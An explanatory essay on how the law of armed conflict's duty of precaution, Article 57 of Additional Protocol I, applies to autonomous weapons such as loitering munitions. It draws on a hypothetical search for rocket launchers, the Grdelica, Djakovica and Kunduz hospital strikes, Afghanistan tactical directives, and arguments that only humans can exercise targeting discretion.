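# Autonomous weapons and the legal duty to adapt the means and methods of attack

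## The legal duty and the weapon

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, limits how parties to a war may fight. It requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians. They must choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The main written source of these duties is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

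Autonomous weapons make it unclear how to carry out that duty. Once activated, such a weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The people who must take precautions may therefore have no role just before a strike, when the situation may differ from the one they planned for. Governments, militaries and lawyers disagree about what the law requires in that case.

### A search for rocket launchers

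Suppose an enemy battery of mobile rocket launchers fires from farmland and drives off before anyone can locate it. The opposing commander sends a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area in search of a target and destroys itself in the strike. Before launch, staff load a description of the launcher, draw the boundary of the search area, set a one-hour limit and check recent images, which show empty roads. Twenty minutes after launch, a column of civilian lorries enters the search area. Each launcher is a rack of tubes on a lorry chassis, so the munition's sensors may register much the same shape for a launcher and a civilian lorry. Some of the lorries are also about to pass close to a launcher.

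Munitions of roughly this kind exist, but it is hard to establish how much they do without an operator. Research on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) found that most manufacturers say the release of force remains under human control, while some hint that their munitions can attack without human intervention.

Institutes that study the law use similar cases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) included an anti-armour loitering munition in a scenario exercise. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), produced for the UN's disarmament research institute, is a catalogue of scenarios in which users can change the presence of civilians or the quality of communications and then reassess their legal conclusions. States agree that the law applies to these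 weapons but disagree on how. The compendium cites earlier work by the UN institute that traced many of these differences to long-standing disagreements about the law itself, which autonomous weapons amplify.

### How the duty is put together

Additional Protocol I does not state a separate duty to change weapons or tactics when circumstances change. Lawyers derive one from Article 57, chiefly from its provisions on constant care, the choice of means and methods, cancelling or suspending an attack, and the choice between objectives. The table summarizes the article's main provisions. Its last column shows the corresponding rule of customary law, following the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that argues for a new treaty on these weapons.

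| Provision | What it requires | Whom it names | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations | No one in particular | 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | All feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 17 |
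| 57(2)(a)(iii) | No decision to launch an attack if the expected incidental harm is excessive | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 18 |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the expected incidental harm excessive | No one in particular | 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | No one in particular | 20 |
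| 57(3) | Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, choosing the one that endangers civilians least | No one in particular | 21 |

The article's last two paragraphs require reasonable precautions at sea and in the air, and prohibit reading the article as authorising attacks on civilians.

Constant care has the widest reach because it covers military operations generally, not only attacks. Lawyers dispute whether the attack begins only when the weapon picks out a particular vehicle, but the duty applies while the munition flies and searches in either case. A road that fills with lorries raises the risk to civilians. The higher that risk, the more care the rule demands, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre.

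Article 57(2)(a)(ii) is the provision that specifically covers weapons and tactics. "Means" are the weapons, so sending a munition with a smaller warhead would change the means. "Methods" are the way an attacker uses them, such as the timing or angle of a strike, so waiting until the lorries have gone would change the method.

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected incidental harm would be excessive. This presupposes that somebody finds out. If the munition sends no pictures back and nobody else is watching the road, the lorries' arrival never becomes apparent to a person who could act on it. The ICRC nonetheless infers from this continuing obligation that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions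 on their own.

Article 57(3) matters mostly at the planning stage. If destroying the battery's ammunition store would stop the launchers from firing just as well, and the store stands far from any road, the commander must attack the store instead. The same reasoning could apply during the search if the munition detected two launchers and only one had lorries nearby.

Together, these provisions leave a gap. If the lorries stop near a real launcher, destroying it might still be proportionate, because the launcher is firing on a town and the expected harm to the drivers, however grave, is not excessive by comparison. Article 57(2)(b) would then not require anyone to stop the attack, even though waiting ten minutes might spare the drivers altogether. Any obligation to wait has to come from the rule on means and methods, supported by the duty of constant care. That rule binds "those who plan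 or decide upon an attack", so whether it still applies after launch depends on whether anyone is still planning or deciding. Someone usually is when the aircraft is piloted, but this is disputed for the loitering munition.

Behind all of this stands the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4), which covers three kinds of attack:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
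- attacks with a method or means that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a method or means whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

In the lorry case, whether the attack is banned as indiscriminate depends largely on what the commander could foresee. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a user activates an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. It considers this an indiscriminate attack, and takes the same view of a user who does not know what else might trigger the weapon. So if lorries use a market road through the farmland every morning, the launch itself may be unlawful, and no later adjustment would make it lawful. The duty to adapt matters separately if the commander checked, had good reason to expect an empty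 road, and was wrong.

### Two ways of hitting the lorries

The munition might mistake a lorry for a launcher and strike it, or it might correctly strike a launcher and kill passing drivers. The two events could look alike from the roadside, but different rules govern them.

Striking a lorry by mistake is a problem of distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed only at military objectives and combatants. The corresponding precaution, under Article 57(2)(a)(i), is to verify the target. Killing drivers next to a real launcher is incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) concerns only incidental harm, which it obliges the attacker to avoid or at least minimise. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

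An attacker has to verify the target before weighing the harm. In the working paper *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out that proportionality arises only in attacks on military objectives, so an attacker who has not yet verified the target cannot complete the proportionality assessment. The commander in the lorry case can estimate before launch how many people a blast near a typical launcher might kill, but that estimate does not apply if the munition hits a lorry by mistake.

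In practice, the same adjustment often serves both rules. Moving the boundary of the search area away from the road, or shortening the search, makes a mistaken match less likely and also keeps bystanders out of the blast. A video link that lets an operator look before the strike may reveal that a supposed launcher is a lorry carrying vegetables, or that people are standing around a real one. This overlap is probably why writers on the subject often speak of adapting an attack without saying which harm they have in mind. The distinction still matters, because a weapon could be excellent at telling launchers from lorries but unable to detect who is standing nearby.

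The type of target also affects the risk of a mistake. A rocket launcher, like a tank or a military radar, is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military whatever its current use. A civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned to carry troops is a military objective only while they use it that way. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons less risky against objectives by nature, because their status is less likely to change between activation and strike and because they are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The first reason applies to the rocket launcher in this case, but the second is weaker because the launcher is easy to confuse with the traffic around it.

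### Who owes the duty, and how much it demands

Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the lorry case that certainly includes the commander who approves the launch, and probably the staff who draw the search area. The provision on cancelling and suspending attacks doesn't specify who must act, so it can also cover an operator who only watches the feed and has an abort button. According to a talk on precautions published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), the duty falls on people who have both the authority and the practical ability to take the precaution. Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only commanders above a particular level. The speaker saw no reason to read the Protocol that way, and added that the duty usually lasts until the attack is carried out and sometimes continues during it.

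How much each of these people must do depends on the word "feasible", which Article 57 does not define. The accepted meaning comes from later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. These include cost, danger to one's own forces, the urgency of the mission and the lives at stake on the road. For example, asking the crew of a surveillance drone already overhead to check the road takes a minute, but waiting for a drone that is two hours away may not be feasible if the launchers are firing on a town.

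The standard also applies to gathering information. Commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them. The ICRC says they must do everything feasible to obtain this information and keep it current until the launch, and must continue collecting it during the attack where feasible.

Precautions are therefore a duty of conduct. An attacker must do what is feasible with the information available, but need not guarantee that no civilian dies. A commander who took every feasible step has not broken Article 57 even if the attack killed the drivers, while one who checked nothing has broken it even if the munition landed in an empty field. Article 51(4), however, bans indiscriminate attacks outright, so the lack of a better weapon is no excuse. The treaty rule on cancelling and suspending attacks also omits the word "feasible". Under that rule, an attack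 "shall be cancelled or suspended" once the relevant facts become apparent, whereas customary Rule 19 requires only that a party do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. That difference could matter a good deal for a munition that nobody can recall.

Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It matters here because several military powers, including the United States and Israel, have not joined Additional Protocol I. Rules 15 to 21 of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law restate Article 57 provision by provision. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. A state outside the treaty can still dispute the exact wording of a rule, as the example of Rule 19 suggests, but it can hardly deny that it must take precautions.

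### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon share a core test, which is whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. The US Department of Defense uses this test in its directive on autonomy in weapons, and so does the ICRC. People may still be able to intervene after activation. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can step in. The loitering munition in the lorry case is an autonomous weapon with or without an abort link, but whether it has one will make a large difference to what the law can reasonably require of the operator.

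The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence either. It covers mines and the gun systems that defend warships against missiles, such as the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980.

People make many of the important choices before activation. They choose the warhead, the target profile, and where and for how long the weapon may search. The target profile is a stored description, such as a radar signature or a vehicle shape, that the weapon compares with its sensor data. After activation, the weapon's sensors and software determine which object triggers the strike, and so exactly when and where it happens. The user therefore does not choose the particular vehicle and will probably not know in advance which one it will be. In the lorry case, the staff have chosen to strike launchers of this type, in this area, within the hour, and the munition's software selects the one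 by the bridge at 9.40.

Sari warns against treating target selection as something the machine does alone. In military practice, selecting a target means narrowing a large pool of candidates in stages, and a weapon like this one performs only some of the late stages, after people have chosen the category and its criteria. This is a fair correction to the common phrase about machines "choosing their own targets", but the difficulty remains because the rules on verification and incidental harm concern the particular vehicle struck and whoever is near it.

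Two related technologies fall outside the definition. Software that scans drone footage and marks a likely launcher on a screen, leaving an officer to order the strike, is a decision-support system because it informs an attack but applies no force. A missile that an operator fires at a particular launcher already selected on the screen is also excluded, even if it steers itself and locks on to the launcher during flight. The US directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. *Target Selection by Machines*, a post by Sari on the Lieber Institute's website, distinguishes autonomous weapons from both technologies by their capacity to select a target without human intervention. The missile's operator can verify the launcher before firing, whereas the loitering munition's operator has no particular vehicle to verify at launch.

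The line is harder to draw when people specify the target narrowly but not completely. This problem came up in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair explained that a weapon still fits this description if people set only a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. By that reading, the description clearly covers the munition in the lorry case. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a later United Nations transcript, it agreed on elements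 of a possible instrument but did not settle whether that instrument should be binding.

The lorry case also differs from how such weapons are mostly used today. Militaries have typically used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out, and many of the weapons are fixed in position. The ICRC sees a trend towards more types of targets and more varied settings, and names loitering munitions as an example. Whether someone can still change the attack after launch matters more when the commander has less control over who enters the search area.

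## How commanders change weapons and tactics to spare civilians

People who doubt that anyone can adapt an autonomous attack usually compare it with a crewed one. A pilot hunting the same rocket launchers might see the lorries and wait, approach from another direction, or fly home. Commanders have many such choices, most of them older than guided weapons. Investigators have reconstructed a few attacks in enough detail to show that people use these choices well in some cases and poorly in others.

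### What an attacker can change

The most obvious change is to use a smaller warhead, whose blast and fragments travel a shorter distance. But halving the explosive shortens the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure by only about a fifth, because that distance grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass. Switching to a more accurate munition can therefore help more. A guided bomb that lands within a few metres of a launcher can destroy it with a small charge, while a crew dropping unguided bombs needs a large charge or several bombs.

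The fuze determines when a bomb detonates. A bomb that bursts above the ground scatters fragments widely. A delay of a few thousandths of a second lets the bomb bury itself in soil or pass through a roof first, so the earth or walls absorb much of the blast. If the target were a launcher on soft farmland near a road, a delayed fuze would protect people on the road, provided the buried explosion still wrecked the launcher.

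The aimpoint is the exact spot the attacker tries to hit. Moving it from the middle of the launcher to the end farthest from the road adds only a few metres of distance, but a similar shift on a large factory can add a hundred. Bombs that miss tend to fall long or short along the aircraft's line of flight, so a pilot who flies parallel to the road keeps most misses in the fields. The angle of impact also matters, because fragments fly mainly sideways from the casing and tilting the bomb changes where they go.

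An attacker who knows when people use a place can strike when it is empty. The right hour depends on the building, since offices empty at night while houses fill up. Darkness also makes it harder for a crew to recognise what they are looking at.

More observation can give the commander a reason to change another part of the attack, though it doesn't change the explosion itself. An hour of drone footage might show that lorries use the road every ten minutes. A pilot might also fly lower to see better, at greater risk of fire from the ground.

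Ground troops can get close enough to look inside a lorry, and they can use rifles where an aircraft would use bombs. But they risk their own lives, and their operations also kill civilians. According to the *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010) by UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, 98 civilians died in 2009 in search operations by Afghan government and international forces.

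The remaining choices are to wait, to attack something else, such as the battery's ammunition store, or not to attack at all. Waiting does little harm if the launcher is idle, but people may die if the launcher is about to fire on a town.

Commanders must choose the option least harmful to civilians only when it is feasible. In judging feasibility, they may consider stocks of each weapon and likely future needs, as well as urgency and the danger to friendly forces. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, adopted this view from the British general and military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers.

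### Where NATO makes the choice

Large militaries spread these choices over a long sequence of decisions. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, staff use deliberate targeting, which usually takes days or longer, for targets they know about in advance. They use dynamic targeting for targets that turn up too late for full planning and need an immediate response, sometimes within minutes.

Sari describes deliberate targeting as a series of filters. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, decides the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts then find candidates and record where each one is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. Reviewers check whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Candidates that pass go on a target list, sometimes with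 restrictions, while hospitals and other protected places go on a no-strike list.

Staff choose the weapon later in the process. In a step called weaponeering, specialists work out which munition, fuze and aimpoint would do the required damage. They also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The proportionality assessment belongs at this stage too, because the expected harm depends on the weapon. If the estimate is too high, staff can consider a smaller bomb or a night attack and recalculate. Once the commander approves, the target goes to the air, land or naval command that will carry out the attack.

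That command settles the route and timing, and it may have to revise part of the plan if the recommended munition is unavailable. The crew then have to obtain positive identification, which means confirming by eye, sensor or other means that the object in front of them is the one on the list. At that point they can still shift the aimpoint, circle round or refuse to release, but they can use only the weapons the aircraft is carrying. Loading the aircraft therefore largely settles what the law calls the means of attack, but the crew can change the methods until release. After release, a crew guiding a bomb by laser can sometimes steer it into an empty field if they react in time.

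The launchers in the lorry case would be a dynamic target, for which staff work through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Staff choose the weapon in the "target" step, when they match the object with whatever aircraft or artillery can reach it in time. They ask much the same questions as in deliberate targeting, but Sari notes that, according to US doctrine, they can expect to know less about the target when they answer.

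NATO doctrine requires a legal assessment before any engagement, whichever process staff use. However, its procedures do not apply to close combat and do not limit self-defence. They therefore leave out many strikes that soldiers request under fire, which allow the least time to think. American troops cited self-defence for the attack that hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

### A train on the Grdelica bridge

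On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, which NATO described as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The crew launched a camera-guided bomb from many miles away. According to NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, the person guiding the bomb saw a flash of movement on a small screen less than a second before impact. The movement was a passenger train, and it was too late to divert the bomb, which cut a carriage in half.

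The bridge was still standing, so the aircraft made another pass. The crew aimed the second bomb at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. But the train had slid forward, smoke and cloud blocked the view, and the second bomb hit the train as well. At least ten people died.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had before the first impact. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* cites German press reports that the cockpit video NATO showed to the press ran at three times its true speed. NATO's spokesman told Amnesty that staff sped up the tapes because they had so many to review. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the footage, concluded that the crew had much more time than Clark had claimed. The ICTY committee replied that even on Wenz's estimate, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven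 or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft and with other tasks to perform.

The committee found that the bridge was a legitimate military objective and that the crew had not deliberately targeted the train. It saw insufficient grounds to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident.

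That recommendation does not establish that the crew took every feasible precaution. The committee was deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, worked only from documents and never visited Yugoslavia. The second bomb is hard to defend as a precaution. Clark said the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission", but Amnesty questioned that reason for continuing. Changing the aimpoint could hardly have helped, because the train had five carriages and the bridge was only about 50 metres long by Wenz's estimate. Waiting would have helped, and Clark's account does not explain why the bridge had to be destroyed that morning.

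Two days later NATO crews did stop an attack, but only after bombing that killed some 70 to 75 civilians. Flying at about 15,000 feet, above the reach of Yugoslav air defences, pilots saw burning villages near Djakovica in Kosovo and took the vehicles nearby for Serb forces. They bombed vehicles on the roads from about 11.10. At about 12.40 someone raised a doubt, because Serb military convoys did not usually travel in such large groups. An order to suspend the attacks until somebody could verify the target seems to have followed at about 13.00.

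The committee credited the crews with stopping as soon as they became aware of civilians, but its own timeline shows roughly twenty minutes between the first recorded doubt and the order to stop. It thought the crews could have benefited from looking earlier and from a lower altitude, but did not consider the failure reckless enough for criminal charges. At some point the air commander told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch, which the committee quoted, took this change as a sign that NATO recognised its earlier precautions were insufficient.

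### Orders to a whole force in Afghanistan

A commander can change many attacks at once by issuing a rule that applies to all troops. The best-documented examples are the tactical directives of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, which told troops when they could use force. General David McKiernan issued the first in 2008. On 2 July 2009 his successor, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a stricter one that limited air support in populated areas. General David Petraeus revised it in August 2010.

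Civilian deaths fell steeply over this period, according to the UN mission's figures. The numbers below come from its reports for 2009 and 2010, except the figure for the first half of 2009, which comes from the Afghanistan Analysts Network (2010), a research group. The figure for the second half of 2009 is the year's total of 359 minus the first-half figure.

| Period | Civilian deaths from air strikes | Directive |
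|---|---|---|
| All of 2008 | 552 | McKiernan's, issued during the year |
| January to June 2009 | 191 | McKiernan's |
| July to December 2009 | 168 | McChrystal's, from 2 July |
| January to June 2010 | 69 | McChrystal's |
| July to December 2010 | 102 | Petraeus's revision, from 1 August |

UNAMA judged that the fall in 2009 appeared to result from McChrystal's directive. The war had not eased, as total civilian deaths rose from 2,118 in 2008 to 2,412 in 2009, mostly because insurgents killed more people. Air operations also continued, and UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2010* recorded a large increase in air strikes in the second half of 2010. Crews flew 33,679 missions in support of troops that year and released weapons on 5,101 of those missions.

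The half-yearly figures make the cause less certain. Deaths in early 2009 were already below the 2008 average before McChrystal issued his order. McKiernan's directive may account for some of this, but fighting in Afghanistan also varied with the season. In the six months after McChrystal's order, deaths fell only from 191 to 168, and the sharp drop came later.

Single strikes also distort the figures. One in Bala Baluk district killed 64 civilians in May 2009, and another in Kunduz province killed 74 that September. Excluding those two strikes, deaths fell by about a quarter from the first half of 2009 to the second. The UN mission recorded 65 air strikes that killed civilians in 2009, and 58 that killed or injured them in 2010. Because the number of incidents changed little, most of the improvement came from fewer deaths in each one.

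The September strike, two months after McChrystal's directive, also shows how an order can fail. Taliban fighters had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a river bed, and invited villagers to take the fuel. The air strike came several hours later, while people were still collecting it. UNAMA concluded that the presence of many civilians "should have been apparent".

UNAMA named other possible causes, including the change of commander and a clearer chain of command after McChrystal took charge of both the NATO-led and the American forces. Their effects are hard to separate from the directive's, since a general who writes such an order is also likely to press subordinates to follow it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in late 2010 that units had applied the rules unevenly. Some officers were more cautious than the rules required, because they feared that killing civilians by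 mistake would hurt their careers. Petraeus told officers not to add restrictions of their own.

Dawn also gave a very different count, of 59 civilian deaths from air operations between January and mid-November 2010. That was about 5 per cent below the 62 in its comparison period, whereas UNAMA reported a 52 per cent fall for the year. Such counts depend heavily on who investigates and whom they accept as a civilian.

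The rise in civilian deaths in late 2010 is some evidence that commanders' orders can increase such deaths as well as reduce them. Petraeus's revision made air strikes easier to use, while still requiring troops to do everything possible to avoid putting civilians at risk. The UN mission linked the extra deaths to the heavier use of aircraft. On balance, the directives probably saved a good number of lives, but the figures are not enough to establish how many.

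### The Kunduz hospital

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the attack on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz on 3 October 2015. The crew of an AC-130U, a gunship that circles its target, watched the building for 68 minutes before opening fire. They had doubts, asked questions and at one point found a different compound that fitted the coordinates better. They then fired 211 rounds into the hospital in half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes how this happened.

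The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help American and Afghan troops in Kunduz, so the crew left without much of their usual information. They did not have the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Doctors Without Borders, the charity that ran the hospital, had also sent its location to several commands. A communications system failed on the way. Over the city, the aircraft took defensive measures to avoid a threat from the ground, and these made its sensors less accurate.

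Afghan forces were planning to enter a government compound that the Taliban held. A controller on the ground, who directed aircraft for the American commander there, radioed the compound's coordinates to the crew, but the coordinates led to the middle of a field. The crew saw a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital, and asked whether it was the objective. Fifteen seconds later the controller confirmed that it was.

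The crew had its best chance to correct the mistake when the aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors worked better. A crew member entered the coordinates again and found another compound about 400 metres from the hospital. The navigator rightly asked for a fuller description, and the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital fitted that description well enough that the crew went back to treating it as the target.

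The controller and the ground commander could see neither the hospital nor the real objective, and were relaying what Afghan soldiers had told them. They answered each of the crew's questions confidently, though their view was no better than the crew's. The crew could have read out the coordinates of the building they were watching, which might have exposed the error, but they did so only seconds before firing.

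The rules of engagement should also have stopped the attack. When the crew reported nine men in the hospital grounds, the controller declared them hostile because the Taliban held the compound. Investigators found that this directly violated the force's tactical guidance. The controller later asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghan troops, which the investigators called an unauthorised use of offensive fire. One crew member worried that the instructions were vague. When the crew asked which rule allowed the strike, the controller cited collective self-defence, although nobody at the hospital had shown hostile intent.

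The gunship opened fire at 2.08 a.m. Hospital staff began calling American officials and others at about 2.19, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The warnings passed through several headquarters, whose staff did not at first know who was firing. The American commander on the ground halted the strike at about 2.38, so nearly two-thirds of the firing came after the first warning. American investigators counted 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42, including 14 of its staff.

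General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some of the personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He did not regard their failures as a war crime because they were unintentional. Sixteen people faced possible disciplinary or administrative action, and nobody faced criminal charges.

The attack at Kunduz undermines the assumption that a person watching the target will notice when an attack has become unlawful. The gunship's crew had more time than most attackers get and a working radio link to the people directing them, but they had no reliable way to check what those people told them. The case does not show that a machine would have done better. An autonomous weapon with the hospital's coordinates in its memory might have held its fire, but the gunship could have carried those coordinates too.

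### How quickly people can adapt

Some adaptations take only seconds, such as holding fire, shifting the aimpoint, breaking off a run or sometimes steering a falling bomb away. They all depend on somebody noticing the civilians in time and being free to act. At Grdelica, the crew had too little time to react before the first bomb hit, but they knew about the train before the second and attacked anyway.

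Stopping an attack from outside takes longer because the message has to reach the right person. It took about twenty minutes from the first recorded doubt at Djakovica, and about the same from the first warning at Kunduz. A munition that searches for an hour leaves enough time for such a message, if it can receive one.

Changing weapons usually takes hours unless an aircraft with the right munition is already nearby. Sending ground troops, waiting for nightfall, or planning an attack on another target also usually takes hours. Commanders can make these changes before launching an autonomous weapon just as they can before sending a crew.

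Other changes need orders that apply across a force. No single crew could have decided how the whole force in Afghanistan would use air power near villages. After the Kunduz strike, the American military required crews to load no-strike data before take-off, the Press Herald reported. Campbell also recommended a review after every strike on a building and a standard procedure for using the no-strike list. Such orders can stay in force after the people who learned the lesson have left, but they are usually issued only after civilians have died.

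These cases probably make crews look worse than they are, because investigators write reports about attacks that went wrong, while a pilot who sees a bus and flies home leaves little trace in public records. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often last-second restraint works. Autonomous weapons put this kind of adaptation most in doubt, because the slower kinds do not require anyone to be watching when the weapon strikes.

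## The view that only a person can carry out the duty

Some lawyers and campaigners think an autonomous weapon can never satisfy Article 57, however carefully people set it up. In the lorry case, they would say that a person must decide what to do once the lorries are on the road, and that the commander cannot leave this decision to the munition's software. If they are right, attackers may use only weapons that leave the final decision to strike with a person.

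### What better software could answer

People who hold this view often conflate three claims: that software is not yet good enough, that the law reserves the task for people, and that delegating it would be wrong even if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do.

The claim about software is the most familiar. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of modern warfare, describes it as the critics' core objection. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* gives a typical version, saying that today's technology still struggles to tell military from civilian objects consistently in real time, and that it relies on preset metrics where proportionality calls for a judgement in context. Better software could solve part of this problem. Engineers can test whether a munition tells launchers from lorries, and improve it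 until it does as well as a pilot. Testing its judgement of proportionality is much harder, because experienced commanders disagree about how many deaths would be excessive, so engineers have no agreed set of right answers to test against.

Whether the law reserves the task for people doesn't depend on how accurate a machine is. If a statute requires a doctor to certify a death, a machine's certificate doesn't satisfy it, even if the machine never makes a mistake. The moral claim doesn't depend on accuracy either. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, sets reliability aside and argues that a decision to end a human life requires a conscience.

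Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, has relied on all of these claims. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, it said that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards. Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied that weapons which cannot meet those standards are unlawful even without a ban. That is fair, but a treaty can still be useful when states disagree about what existing law requires.

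The group's later case puts more weight on human judgement. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that people should decide on force because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. The paper says only that a machine would find this very difficult, so the argument is still partly a prediction about technology. Human Rights Watch also wants people to control individual attacks as well as overall operations, which it thinks only a ban can secure. A person would presumably meet that standard by approving the strike on the launcher by the bridge, but not by approving an hour's search for launchers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated the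 call for a treaty in November, days before a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### Discretion that nobody exercises

The most developed legal argument comes from Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. These two Israeli legal scholars were dissatisfied with the usual debate. People who judge the weapons by results can answer any objection by predicting better technology. People who object on principle may have to accept more civilian deaths just to keep a machine out of the decision. Lieblich and Benvenisti turned instead to administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. Lieblich's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), a talk to a UN meeting of experts, sets out the steps:

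1. A state that uses force against individuals exercises power over them, much as a government does. Older law treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy, and the American army's Lieber Code of 1863 expected them to suffer the hardships of war. Today an advanced military more often fights an armed group in a failing state, where the attacker may be the only authority able to protect civilians.
2. An official with discretion must keep using it. That means considering each case on its facts and never committing in advance to decide every case the same way. Lieblich and Benvenisti read the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) as a duty of this kind, which binds commanders and subordinates until the last moment before they fire.
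3. Programming settles the decision in advance. The munition applies criteria that people chose before launch. It lacks metacognition, the ability to reflect on its own thinking, so it cannot recognise that the criteria suit the case badly.
4. When the munition strikes at 9.40, therefore, nobody exercises the discretion that the attacker owes at that moment.

Lieblich gives two reasons why officials must keep deciding. The first is respect for the people affected. The drivers are entitled to have somebody consider them, and a program written before they arrived does not do that. The second is that fixed rules will produce bad decisions over the long run, since nobody can foresee every situation in a war. A good result in one strike does not refute this, because the duty concerns how the attacker decides across many strikes.

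Lieblich rejects the reply that the programmers and the commander have already exercised discretion, saying that they did so at the wrong time. Lieblich also argues that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not really made the decision, while a weapon that the commander can predict exactly is too crude to meet the law's complex standards. Programming the munition to hold fire in complicated situations would not help, because recognising one itself takes discretion.

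The dilemma is weaker than it looks. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to a set area, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. As Sari explains, people decide beforehand what counts as a target and how certain the match must be. A commander can predict fairly well what the weapon will attack, and it does not need to be very sophisticated to recognise an object that is military by nature. But it cannot detect a farmer standing beside the antenna from a radar emission, so Lieblich's point holds for incidental harm.

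Administrative law may also allow more than Lieblich suggests. He cites a British case reported in 1971, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, for the ban on binding one's discretion. A government department had refused grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had bought many gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, accepting that an authority may follow a firm rule if it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a commander could let the munition apply a fixed target profile while an operator watched the feed, ready to call off the strike if lorries appeared. Lieblich suggests that a weapon people can adjust until the last minute is possibly not autonomous at all, though under the usual definition it is. His disagreement with people who accept supervised weapons may therefore be partly about what counts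 as autonomous, and both views would rule out a munition that nobody can reach.

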